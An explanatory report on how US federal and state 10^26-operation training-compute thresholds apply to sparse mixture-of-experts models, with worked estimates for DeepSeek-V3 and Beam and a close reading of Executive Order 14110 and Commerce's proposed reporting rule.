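# How US training-compute thresholds count sparse AI models

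## What are sparse models, and which US rules count training operations?

A training-compute threshold is a legal test that picks out AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The federal government, California and New York have all written such tests since 2023, and all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Depending on the rule, a developer whose model passes the threshold has to report to the government, publish safety documents, or get a licence before sending the model abroad.

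The test is fairly easy to apply to an ordinary model but harder to apply to a sparse one. A sparse model uses only some of its parts on any given piece of text, so training it takes far fewer operations than training an ordinary model of the same size on the same text. The ordinary model may need several times as many. Whether a sparse model falls under a rule can therefore depend on exactly what the rule counts.

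### Operations, parameters and tokens

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication or an addition. Most of the rules mention both integer operations, which involve whole numbers, and floating-point operations (FLOP), which involve numbers stored as a string of digits with an exponent, much as in scientific notation. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the earliest of the rules, defines both to include any "mathematical operation or assignment" on such numbers. An assignment is the step in which a computer stores a value.

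Almost all the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate and usually count it as two operations. Counting it as one would halve every total, so a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would fall below the 10^26 threshold. A note in the reporting rule that the Department of Commerce proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) counts D = A × B + C as two operations.

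A total number of operations is also easy to confuse with a speed, because the abbreviations look alike. The 10^26 figure is the total for a whole training run, while the speed of chips and computing clusters is measured in operations per second. Executive Order 14110 has a separate test for clusters, set at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running continuously at full speed, a cluster of that size would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so they would take longer.

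All this arithmetic produces a set of numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, describes the process in a 2025 rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. An AI model is a program that performs a series of mathematical operations on whatever the user enters. Numerical values inside the program give the results of some operations more weight than others. Before training, these values are of no use and the program's output is largely meaningless. During training, developers feed the program large quantities of data while an algorithm evaluates its outputs and adjusts the values, a little at a time, until the outputs improve.

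A model's parameters, also called weights, are the learned numbers stored in it. The total parameter count includes all of them. It determines how much memory the model takes up, and people usually quote it when they say how big a model is.

Language models are trained on tokens, which are short chunks of text, often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Developers train large models on trillions of them. For each token, the computer does a forward pass, which runs the token through the model to predict what comes next, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter involved should change to improve the prediction. Training compute is the total number of operations in both passes, over every token.

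In a dense model, every token passes through all or nearly all of the parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so for a given amount of text, compute grows in proportion to the model's size. A dense model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

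Mixture-of-experts models, the main kind of sparse model, break that link. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which in turn transforms the list of numbers representing a token. In a dense model, part of each layer is a large block of parameters that processes every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many or all of the layers replace that block with several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router.

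A toy layer might have 8 experts, each with one million parameters, and use 2 of them for each token. Each token arrives as a list of 500 numbers. The router has 4,000 parameters, 500 for each expert. It multiplies the token's numbers by these parameters to get eight scores, one per expert. It keeps the two highest, say those of experts 3 and 7, and converts them into shares that add up to one, say 0.6 and 0.4. Experts 3 and 7 then process the token, while the other six do no arithmetic on it. The layer adds 0.6 times the output of expert 3 to 0.4 times the output of expert 7 and passes the sum to the next layer.

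The toy layer has 8,004,000 total parameters. It uses 2,004,000 of them on each token, those in the router and two experts, and these are its active parameters. In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in one multiply-accumulate (two operations), so the layer performs about 4 million operations per token. Using all eight experts would take about 16 million.

The other six experts are idle only for that token. The next token may go to experts 1 and 3, and the one after that to experts 5 and 8. If the router spreads the tokens evenly, each expert processes a quarter of them over the course of training. Developers usually take steps to keep the spread reasonably even, because otherwise a router can end up sending nearly all tokens to a few experts. Training therefore adjusts all eight million parameters, although each token uses only about two million of them. In the backward pass,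 each token leads to changes only in the router and the two experts that processed it.

The blocks called "experts" start with random values. Any specialisation among them develops during training and is often hard to describe. Despite the name, nobody assigns one block to chemistry and another to French.

A token that uses 2 of 8 experts in each layer uses more than a quarter of the whole model, because every model also has parts that all tokens pass through. These include the attention blocks, which relate each token to the others around it. For example, a small model with ten of the toy layers and another 20 million shared parameters has about 100 million total parameters and 40 million active ones. Its active share is 40 percent, although each layer uses only a quarter of its experts. Calculating a real sparse model's training compute requires its active parameter count, and the number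 of experts alone is a poor guide to that count.

Developers accept the extra complication because adding experts gives a model more room to store what it learns, while the arithmetic for each token stays nearly the same. However, the machines have to hold every expert in memory, because the model may use any of them for the next token. A sparse model therefore needs a lot of memory but only modest computation per token, which makes it awkward to cover with a rule based on a single number.

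### Weight sparsity is something else

Chip makers use the word "sparsity" for a different saving. A model's parameters are stored in large tables called matrices, and some entries may be zero, or so close to zero that a developer can set them to zero without much harm. Multiplying by zero and adding the product changes nothing, so a chip that can recognise the zeros can skip those steps. Some chips do this when the zeros fall in a regular pattern, such as two in every group of four entries. Skipping half the multiplications can double the speed, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled figure as the chip's peak. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on ordinary matrices may be advertised at 2,000 trillion "with sparsity". The larger figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

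The experts that a router skips for one token contain ordinary learned weights, not zeros, and the model uses them for other tokens. Skipping them requires no special chip feature. Weight sparsity removes the same weights for every token, while routing skips different blocks of weights for different tokens. A model can have either or both.

The distinction has some legal importance because the reporting rule that Commerce proposed in the Federal Register in 2024 uses the phrase "without sparsity". The phrase appears in the rule's test for computing clusters, where it refers to the advertised speed of chips. For example, a cluster with a peak of 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second with sparsity and 0.8 × 10^20 without it falls below the rule's threshold of 10^20, because the second figure is used. The rule's test for training runs doesn't include the phrase, so the phrase doesn't require developers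 to count a sparse model as if it were dense.

### The rules side by side

Six texts matter here, three federal and three from the states. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing powerful models. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which would apply until the department set its own. The rule proposed in September 2024 would have made this reporting quarterly. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to export the parameters of models above the threshold, under entry 4E091 of its control list.

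None of the three is in force today. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and no final version of the reporting rule followed. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the export control, but did not rescind it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, still described the control as legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it only with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed entry 4E091, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

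The current rules are state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade outlet The Paypers. Counsel Stack reproduces the California law's definitions. New York's RAISE Act has two versions. The governor approved the first on 19 December 2025, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2025). That version combined the operation count with several dollar amounts, which Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* sets out. One applied to knowledge distillation, the practice of training one model on another model or on its outputs. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, 2026) dropped the dollar amounts and made the law similar to California's.

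| Rule | Date | Threshold phrase | Dollar test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | None | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| Proposed Commerce reporting rule | 11 September 2024 | "more than 10^26 computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" | None | Proposal only; no final rule |
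| Export control on model weights (4E091) | 15 January 2025 | "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'" | None | Never enforced; rescinded 19 November 2026 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | 19 December 2025 | "greater than 10^26 computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" | Compute cost above $100 million per model, or $5 million if distilled; developer's total above $100 million | Replaced by the amended version |
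| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 27 March 2026 | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | Same as California's | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The first version of the RAISE Act included a $100 million cost threshold in its definition of a frontier model. Under that bill text from the New York State Senate, a model that passed 10^26 operations but fell below the cost threshold was not a frontier model unless it qualified through the distillation provision. The $500 million revenue threshold in the current laws separates large developers from smaller ones and doesn't affect whether a model is a frontier model. The amended text from the New York State Senate keeps 10^26 operations as the test for the model, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats that test as the same one California uses. Some accounts describe the amendment as a move from a compute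 threshold to a revenue threshold, but that is true only of the definition of a large developer.

Federal policy has meanwhile turned to testing what models can do. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 provides for a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" but does not define the term. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies are to identify these models through classified tests of their abilities in cyber operations. Under such tests, neither the number of training operations nor the model's sparsity matters.

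Where a rule does count operations, sparsity can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If the trillion-parameter model from earlier were a mixture-of-experts model with 250 billion active parameters, training it on the same 20 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the threshold. If it used every parameter on every token, training would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. None of the six phrases in the table mentions active parameters, routing or experts. This raises the question of whether 10^26 refers to the arithmetic the developer's machines performed or to the size of the model they trained.

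## How are the training operations of a sparse model counted?

Developers estimate training compute instead of counting each multiplication. One method uses the model's design and the amount of text it trained on, and another uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues described both methods in an early guide, and both are still in use. For a sparse model, the first method requires a choice between active and total parameters, and the two resulting estimates can differ by more than a factor of ten.

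### Six operations per parameter per token

In the forward pass, each parameter used on a token adds one multiply-accumulate (two operations), so a dense model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token.

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because each parameter takes part in two calculations. The first gives how much the prediction error would change if the parameter were slightly larger, which the training algorithm uses to adjust that parameter. The second gives how much the error would change if the number that the parameter multiplies were slightly larger, which the algorithm uses to adjust the layer before. Each calculation is a multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations, so the backward pass adds 4N operations. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model from Meta, contains the same derivation.

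The two passes together take 6N operations per token. For D tokens, training compute C is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D

or "6ND" for short. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this estimate to compare dense models of very different sizes.

The formula's derivation assumes that every token uses every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, idle experts do no arithmetic on a token in the forward or backward pass, so training takes six operations per token for each parameter the token passes through and none for the rest. For C to count the operations performed, N must be the number of active parameters. Using the total number of parameters gives the dense-equivalent count, which is the number of operations training would have taken if every token had gone through every expert.

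### DeepSeek-V3 counted both ways

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a convenient test case because the company published all the numbers the formula needs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion parameters used on each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens.

| | Performed-operations count | Dense-equivalent count |
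|---|---|---|
| Parameters counted (N) | 37 billion active | 671 billion total |
| Operations per token (6N) | 222 billion | 4,026 billion |
| Operations for 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Share of the 10^26 threshold | 3.3 percent | 60 percent |
| Tokens needed to reach 10^26 | about 450 trillion | about 25 trillion |

DeepSeek-V3 falls below the threshold on either count, but by very different margins. On the performed-operations count, which uses the model's 37 billion active parameters, DeepSeek would have needed about 450 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, some thirty times as many as it used. On the dense-equivalent count, it would have needed only 25 trillion, and developers already train on more than that. Two of the worked examples in the European Commission's (2025) July guidelines are small models trained on 36 trillion tokens. A model with DeepSeek-V3's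 design trained on that many tokens would come to 1.4 × 10^26 operations on the dense-equivalent count and 8 × 10^24 on the performed-operations count.

The optimizer, the program that applies the adjustments, performs arithmetic on all 671 billion parameters, but only once per batch of text. Late in training, DeepSeek's batches each held 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or some 63 million tokens. Even at 20 operations per parameter, the update would add only about a millionth to the batch's total operations.

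Estimating DeepSeek-V3's active parameters from the number of experts alone gives a count of training operations that is more than 40 percent too low. The router in each sparse layer picks 8 of 256 experts, or one in 32. One thirty-second of the model's 671 billion parameters is 21 billion, which would give 1.9 × 10^24 operations. Much of the shortfall lies in the attention blocks, which every token passes through. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists 187 million parameters in each layer's attention block. Across 61 layers that makes 11.4 billion, nearly a third of the active total.

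### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission from 6ND is usually in the attention blocks. 6ND includes the operations that multiply each token's numbers by learned parameters, but not those that compare the token with the tokens before it, because the comparisons involve no parameters. The number of operations needed for these comparisons grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because their texts were short relative to the width of their models, meaning the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. By their estimate, the comparisons matter little as long as the text, in tokens, is much shorter than twelve times the width.

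That rule of thumb works less well for DeepSeek-V3. With a width of 7,168 and texts of 4,096 tokens, it suggests an addition of about 5 percent. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from DeepSeek, puts the model's training at about 250 billion operations per token for texts of that length. The formula gives 222 billion, so the true addition is nearly 13 percent. The model's 128 attention heads, which compare tokens, account for the gap. Based on the model's published dimensions, they need about 31 billion operations per token. Leaving these operations out matters more for a sparse model, because routing saves arithmetic in the experts but not in the comparisons. If DeepSeek-V3 used all its parameters on every token, the same 31 billion operations would add less than 1 percent.

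The comparisons take even more operations per token on longer texts. After the main run, DeepSeek trained the model on texts of 32,000 tokens and then of 128,000. The comparisons take about 245 billion operations per token at the shorter length, more than all the active parameters do, and nearly a trillion at the longer one. These two phases covered less than 1 percent of the model's training tokens but took 4.3 percent of its chip time.

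Long texts do not always require so many operations, however. The company Reflection trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with published weights, mainly on sequences of 16,384 tokens. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), comparisons between tokens made up only about 2 percent of its operations. Five of every six attention layers compare each token only with those up to 512 tokens back, and a mask prevents comparisons between tokens from unrelated documents in the same sequence.

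The components specific to mixture-of-experts models need little correction. DeepSeek-V3's routers have 1.8 million parameters per layer, together about 0.3 percent of the model's 37 billion active parameters. Each sparse layer also has a shared expert, a block that processes every token regardless of routing. The shared experts have about 2.6 billion parameters, or 7 percent of the active total, which already includes them. They cause an error only if someone adds them again, or omits them when recalculating the total from the 8 routed experts.

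Researchers also disagree over whether N should include the embedding table, which turns each token into its first list of numbers. The computer only looks up a row of this table, with no multiplication. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out, while a later scaling study, known as Chinchilla, counted all parameters. The choice can matter for small models, but in DeepSeek-V3 the table holds 0.9 billion parameters and changes the count by at most 2.5 percent.

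Some of the arithmetic in training is for parts that the finished model doesn't need. DeepSeek-V3 trained with an extra module that predicts the token after next, which users can discard afterwards. The model's figure of 37 billion active parameters doesn't include this module. If the module's one layer has the same shape as the model's other sparse layers, it adds about 1.6 billion active parameters, which increases the work done on each token by about 4 percent.

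Chips work best on blocks of a fixed size, so some training systems give each expert a fixed number of places per batch. When the router sends an expert too many tokens, the system drops the excess, and those tokens skip that expert. When it sends too few, the system pads the empty places with zeros, which the chip multiplies anyway. Dropping makes 6ND slightly too high, and padding makes it too low. If each expert had 25 percent more places than it needed on average, padding would add about 14 percent to the arithmetic in a model like DeepSeek-V3, whose routed experts hold about 55 percent of the active parameters.

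Both effects shrink when the router spreads tokens evenly. DeepSeek dropped no tokens in training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. In Beam, the busiest expert in a layer ended the main run with only about 4 percent more tokens than an even share.

Recomputation can add more operations. The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take a lot of memory to store. Developers can discard some of these results and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating everything means repeating the forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per active parameter to eight, an increase of one third. DeepSeek recalculated only a few steps that take little compute. Judging by the dimensions of the matrices involved, this added about 7 billion operations per token, or 3 percent. Reflection used no recomputation in Beam's main run but recalculated everything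 in a later phase on long texts.

The 6ND formula needs no correction for low-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek did most of the matrix arithmetic in FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of the more common 16, but an 8-bit multiplication still counts as one multiplication. The format matters only when someone estimates compute from chip speed, because a chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

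Including the attention comparisons, the extra module and the recomputation raises the count for DeepSeek-V3's main run from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 4.0 × 10^24 operations. This increase of about 20 percent makes no legal difference for a model so far below the threshold, but it could put a model with a 6ND estimate of 8.5 × 10^25 over it.

### Text that the model generates

The D in 6ND normally stands for the number of tokens in the main training run, called pre-training. Many models now go through a long second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm reinforces the attempts that score well. Generating an attempt takes only forward passes, so it uses about two operations per active parameter for each token, even if the developer discards the attempt. Training on the attempt takes another six operations per active parameter for each token.

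All of this later training took 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2 percent. Beam's main reinforcement-learning run, by contrast, used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, more than twice the chip time of its pre-training, which used 6,144 chips of the same type for 21.9 days. During the reinforcement-learning run, roughly four to five chips generated text for every chip that trained the model.

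However, chip time is a poor guide to the number of operations in this stage. A model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip fetches a lot of data from memory but does very little arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues describe memory as the main bottleneck in this kind of work. Reinforcement learning may therefore account for a smaller share of Beam's operations than of its chip time. Even so, leaving it out of the count would be hard to defend for a model trained this way.

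A developer may also train a model on text generated by another model. DeepSeek, for example, used knowledge distillation to pass reasoning skills from its R1 series to DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* distinguishes the compute used to train the student model, train the teacher and generate the teacher's outputs, and notes that current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student. The 3.3 × 10^24 figure for DeepSeek-V3 likewise covers only its own pre-training.

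### Counting from chips and hours

The second method, which doesn't require a parameter count, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and utilization (the share of peak speed that goes into the model's arithmetic). Utilization is always well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

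This method yields a performed-operations count, because skipped multiplications take no chip time. For DeepSeek-V3, the dense-equivalent count of 6.0 × 10^25 operations is more than the chips could have performed. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 modified to comply with export rules. To perform that many operations in that time, each chip would have had to average about 6,200 trillion operations per second. The H800's peak speed is 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers and about twice that for 8-bit numbers.

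Zhao and colleagues reported that each chip achieved 385 trillion operations per second in training, or 38.9 percent of its 16-bit peak. Multiplying that rate by 2.664 million chip-hours gives 3.7 × 10^24 operations. The design method gives the same total when attention is included, with 250 billion operations for each of 14.8 trillion tokens.

The match does not independently confirm the operation count, because the utilization figure already depends on that count. The cluster of 2,048 chips processed about 273 billion tokens a day. Multiplying that by 250 billion operations per token, then dividing by the number of chips and the seconds in a day, gives the same 385 trillion operations per second per chip. The match does show that DeepSeek's published chip-hours are consistent with its published number of tokens.

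A more independent check uses a utilization figure from other models. *Estimation*, the guide that the research institute Epoch AI follows for its database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs. At that utilization, training DeepSeek-V3 would have taken between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10^24 operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate 2.9 × 10^24 operations, which it converted to 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million for all stages. The agreement is only rough support, because the calculation assumed that most of the training used texts of 32,000 tokens, eight times the length DeepSeek gave.

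The choice of peak speed can cause a larger error than the choice of utilization. The advertised speed "with sparsity" is twice the ordinary one. It refers to weight sparsity, not to routing, but a reader who knows that DeepSeek-V3 is a "sparse" model could easily pick it. Someone who also picks the 8-bit speed, because DeepSeek trained in FP8, doubles the result again.

| Peak speed assumed (trillion operations per second) | Utilization assumed | Result for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training |
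|---|---|---|
| 989 (16-bit) | 38.9 percent, as reported | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 989 (16-bit) | 30 to 50 percent | 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 989 (16-bit) | 100 percent | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 1,978 (16-bit with weight sparsity) | 38.9 percent | 7.4 × 10^24 |
| 3,956 (8-bit with weight sparsity) | 38.9 percent | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The doubling comes from combining a peak speed with a utilization percentage measured against a different peak. Measured against a peak of 1,978 trillion, the same chips ran at 19.5 percent, and using that figure would bring the result back to 3.7 × 10^24. Even the fourfold error leaves DeepSeek-V3 far below the threshold, but a doubling would lift a model over it from 6 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26.

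Guessing utilization is riskier for sparse models than for dense ones. Experts are spread over many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. In DeepSeek's training, this communication would have added about as much time as the computation itself if the engineers had not run the two at the same time. They also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for the communication.

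Beam's utilization was much lower. It reached 21 percent when pre-training ran smoothly and averaged 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. In later phases on longer texts it fell to 13.7 and then 7.7 percent, partly because Reflection's calculation leaves out the attention comparisons, which take up more of the work as texts get longer. Only 77 percent of the 21.9 days of pre-training went into steps that contributed to the final model. The rest went to failures, restarts, repeated work and other uses of the cluster. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and days, and assumed the typical 30 to 50 percent utilization, would get a total two to four times too high.

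Epoch AI allows for errors of about this size, giving its estimate a 90 percent confidence interval of a factor of three either way when only the utilization is unknown. It prefers to count operations from the design when the details are available. That is a sound approach for a sparse model whose developer has published the active parameters and the number of tokens, since 6ND was about 11 percent below the fuller count for DeepSeek-V3 and 2 percent below for Beam.

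### What the published guidance recommends

In its guide for database staff, Epoch AI says to count only the connections in a sparse model's active experts. It treats a multiply-accumulate as two operations and makes no adjustment for precision. It also records fine-tuning, the later training of a finished base model, separately from the main total, so that total may be lower than the count a legal definition would require for a model with long fine-tuning.

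The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, mentions mixture-of-experts models only once, where it allows developers to ignore the routers and other minor items if all their approximations together change the total by less than 5 percent. It has no separate rule for idle experts. But it calls for the "total compute used", and a 5 percent tolerance could hardly cover a count that treats every expert as active and is many times larger than the work performed.

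The 5 percent limit rules out plain 6ND for DeepSeek-V3, because leaving out the attention comparisons lowers the count by 11 percent. Plain 6ND would pass for Beam. DeepSeek-V3's routers, at 0.3 percent, fall well within the limit. The brief also accepts a hardware estimate, which it describes as total chip-days multiplied by peak speed, without mentioning utilization. Taken literally, that would give 9.5 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3, more than twice the fullest count. The estimate is still useful for screening, because a model that falls below a threshold at full chip speed is certainly below it in practice.

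The European Commission presents 6ND with total parameters as an approximation only for "some dense" language models. For other designs, it has developers count the operations performed in each pass, which in a mixture-of-experts model involve only the active parameters, and it accepts an error of up to 30 percent.

The main disagreements are about computation that leaves no direct trace in the final model. The Frontier Model Forum excludes recomputation, on the grounds that it saves memory without making the model more capable, and abandoned versions of the model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that such exclusions let developers keep their counts artificially low. They would count every operation the hardware performed to produce the final system, even multiplications by zero. They would also count the training of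 a teacher model, unless that model was openly available and free to the developer.

Recomputation is a weak example of their worry, because it adds at most a third to a training run's compute and a developer gains nothing by doing more of it. Teacher models are a stronger example, since a developer could put most of the compute into a teacher and report only the student. On sparsity itself, Casper and colleagues reach the same conclusion as the industry group. They count multiplications by zero because the hardware performs them, and the same reasoning excludes idle experts because the hardware performs no operations on them.

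None of this guidance is binding under the US rules. The January 2025 export control used a version of 6ND of its own.

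## How did Executive Order 14110 and its proposed reporting rule count operations?

Executive Order 14110 and the reporting rule Commerce proposed to implement it both set their thresholds by the number of operations used in training. For a sparse model, this suggests counting only the operations actually performed. But neither document gave a formula like 6ND or mentioned experts or routing. The order also described the models it targeted partly by their number of parameters, without specifying total or active.

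### From "any model" to "any training run"

Section 4.2 of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models whose abilities could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The Secretary was to define the technical conditions that made a model subject to reporting. Until then, section 4.2(b) required reports for "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

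The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have added section 702.7 to Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company would have had to notify the Commerce Department if it conducted "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations" or planned to within six months.

| | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(b) | Proposed section 702.7 |
|---|---|---|
| What the 10^26 test applies to | A model | A training run |
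| One multiply-accumulate | Not specified | Two operations |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second, in a single data centre | Over 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |

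Both tests contain the word "using", which matters for sparse models because a dense-equivalent count would add operations that no machine performed. Nothing in either text calls for adding them. Section 4.2(c) of the order, which dealt with foreign customers of US cloud companies, referred to a model that "requires" more than 10^26 operations. That wording gives the same count, because training a sparse model requires arithmetic only in the experts that the router picks.

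Commerce could have covered dangerous sparse models without reading "using" to include arithmetic that never took place. An argument for the dense-equivalent count would have to rest on the order's purpose, because the threshold was a proxy for dangerous abilities and the idle experts' parameters add to what a model can do. But the order also required the Secretary to update the technical conditions regularly, so if the threshold missed dangerous models, Commerce could have lowered it or added a test for total parameters.

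### Two operations per multiply-accumulate

The order left it slightly unclear what counts as a single operation. Its definitions cover "any mathematical operation or assignment" on a number, and a multiply-accumulate contains a multiplication, an addition and the assignment of the result, so a very literal reader could count three operations instead of the usual two. That would raise the count from six operations per active parameter per token to nine and put a model usually counted at 7 × 10^25 operations just over the threshold.

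Note 1 of the proposed rule removed the doubt by setting the number at two, "consistent with industry conventions". The same count applied to both training runs and clusters, so a developer could compare the work done in training with the rated speed of its chips without converting units. The note is the rule's only instruction on how to count. The rule defines "model weights" and "training run" but not "operation".

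The note doesn't help anyone who wants to include idle experts, since they carry out no multiply-accumulates.

### What "without sparsity" refers to

The proposed rule's test for computing clusters required a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". "Without sparsity" describes the cluster's theoretical maximum, but because it follows "for AI training", a quick reader might think it means that a sparse model should be counted as if it were dense. That reading would multiply DeepSeek-V3's operation count by eighteen.

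The phrase refers to weight sparsity and its effect on the advertised speed of chips. For the fastest version of the H100, NVIDIA's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity and half that without. A cluster would reach 10^20 operations per second with about 25,300 of these chips at the higher rating, or about 50,500 at the lower one. The order did not specify which rating to use, but the proposed rule used the lower one. A company with 40,000 of the chips would therefore not have had to report its cluster, though it would have under the higher rating.

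Routing doesn't affect a chip's rating, so a phrase that adjusts the rating can't determine how many operations a particular model's training used.

The training test takes sparsity into account, and the word "using" is again the better evidence for this. Commerce wrote "without sparsity" in the other paragraph and left it out of the training test, but that omission is weak evidence because the phrase corrects a theoretical maximum, which the training test doesn't have.

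The cluster test was ambiguous because the rule didn't specify a number format, and the H100's 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the 8-bit speed, but using the 16-bit speed would raise the threshold to about 101,000 chips. The training test doesn't have this ambiguity, provided that an operation counts as one at any precision.

### Do several training runs add up?

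The change from "any model" to "any AI model training run" could matter more than sparsity for a model trained in stages. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and then 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The order counted the computing power a model "was trained using", which most naturally means the sum, 1.2 × 10^26. Epoch AI also describes the order as adding up compute across training stages. Under the proposed rule, the result depends on whether the two stages are one training run or two.

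The rule defined "training or training run" as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This included techniques used in pre-training and fine-tuning, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. Because the definition treated "training" and "training run" as the same thing and covered both stages, the two stages together could count as a single run. But "any process" could equally mean that each stage was a separate run. In that case, neither stage in the example would pass 10^26, and a developer could stay below the threshold by dividing the work.

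The narrower reading has a practical advantage for companies that adapt other people's models. A small company might take a published model whose original training used 1.1 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with another 10^22. If all the training that went into the model counts, the company now has a model above the threshold, although it performed only about a ten-thousandth of the operations. If only the company's own run counts, it has nothing to report. The proposed rule would have worked best if it had added up one developer's successive stages and excluded training done by others, but its text didn't make that distinction.

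Developers of mixture-of-experts models can train several models separately, combine them as the experts of a new model, and then train the result so that the parts work together. If eight such models took 1.5 × 10^25 operations each and the final stage took 10^25, the total would be 1.3 × 10^26, but a strict run-by-run test with the order's threshold of 10^26 would not cover the model, because no single run would exceed 1.5 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum recommends treating a model built this way as one model and counting all the computation.

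CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, said in its comments to Commerce that the definition of a training run was unclear. It asked for a list of activities that companies would not have to report. Such a list would have helped with routine fine-tuning, but it wouldn't by itself have settled how to add up operations across the remaining training stages.

### "Tens of billions of parameters"

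Under the order, a dual-use foundation model had to meet five criteria. It had to be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning from the data itself without human labels), contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", be applicable across a wide range of contexts, and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk. The proposed rule used almost the same wording. Neither text gave an exact minimum number of parameters or specified whether to count total or active parameters.

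A mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones meets the size condition if all its parameters count, but not if only the active ones do.

The order is better read as counting total parameters, not active ones. A model "contains" all the parameters stored in it, including those it doesn't use for a particular token. The order also defined a model weight as a numerical parameter "within an AI model" that helps determine its outputs, and every expert's weights do that for some inputs. Counting only active parameters would also have had the odd result that a developer could take a very large and capable model outside the definition by having the router pick fewer experts.

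The order probably used total parameters to decide whether a model was large enough to be a dual-use foundation model, and training operations, which scale with active parameters, to decide whether it passed 10^26. The two measures don't conflict, because one describes the finished model and the other describes the work of training it.

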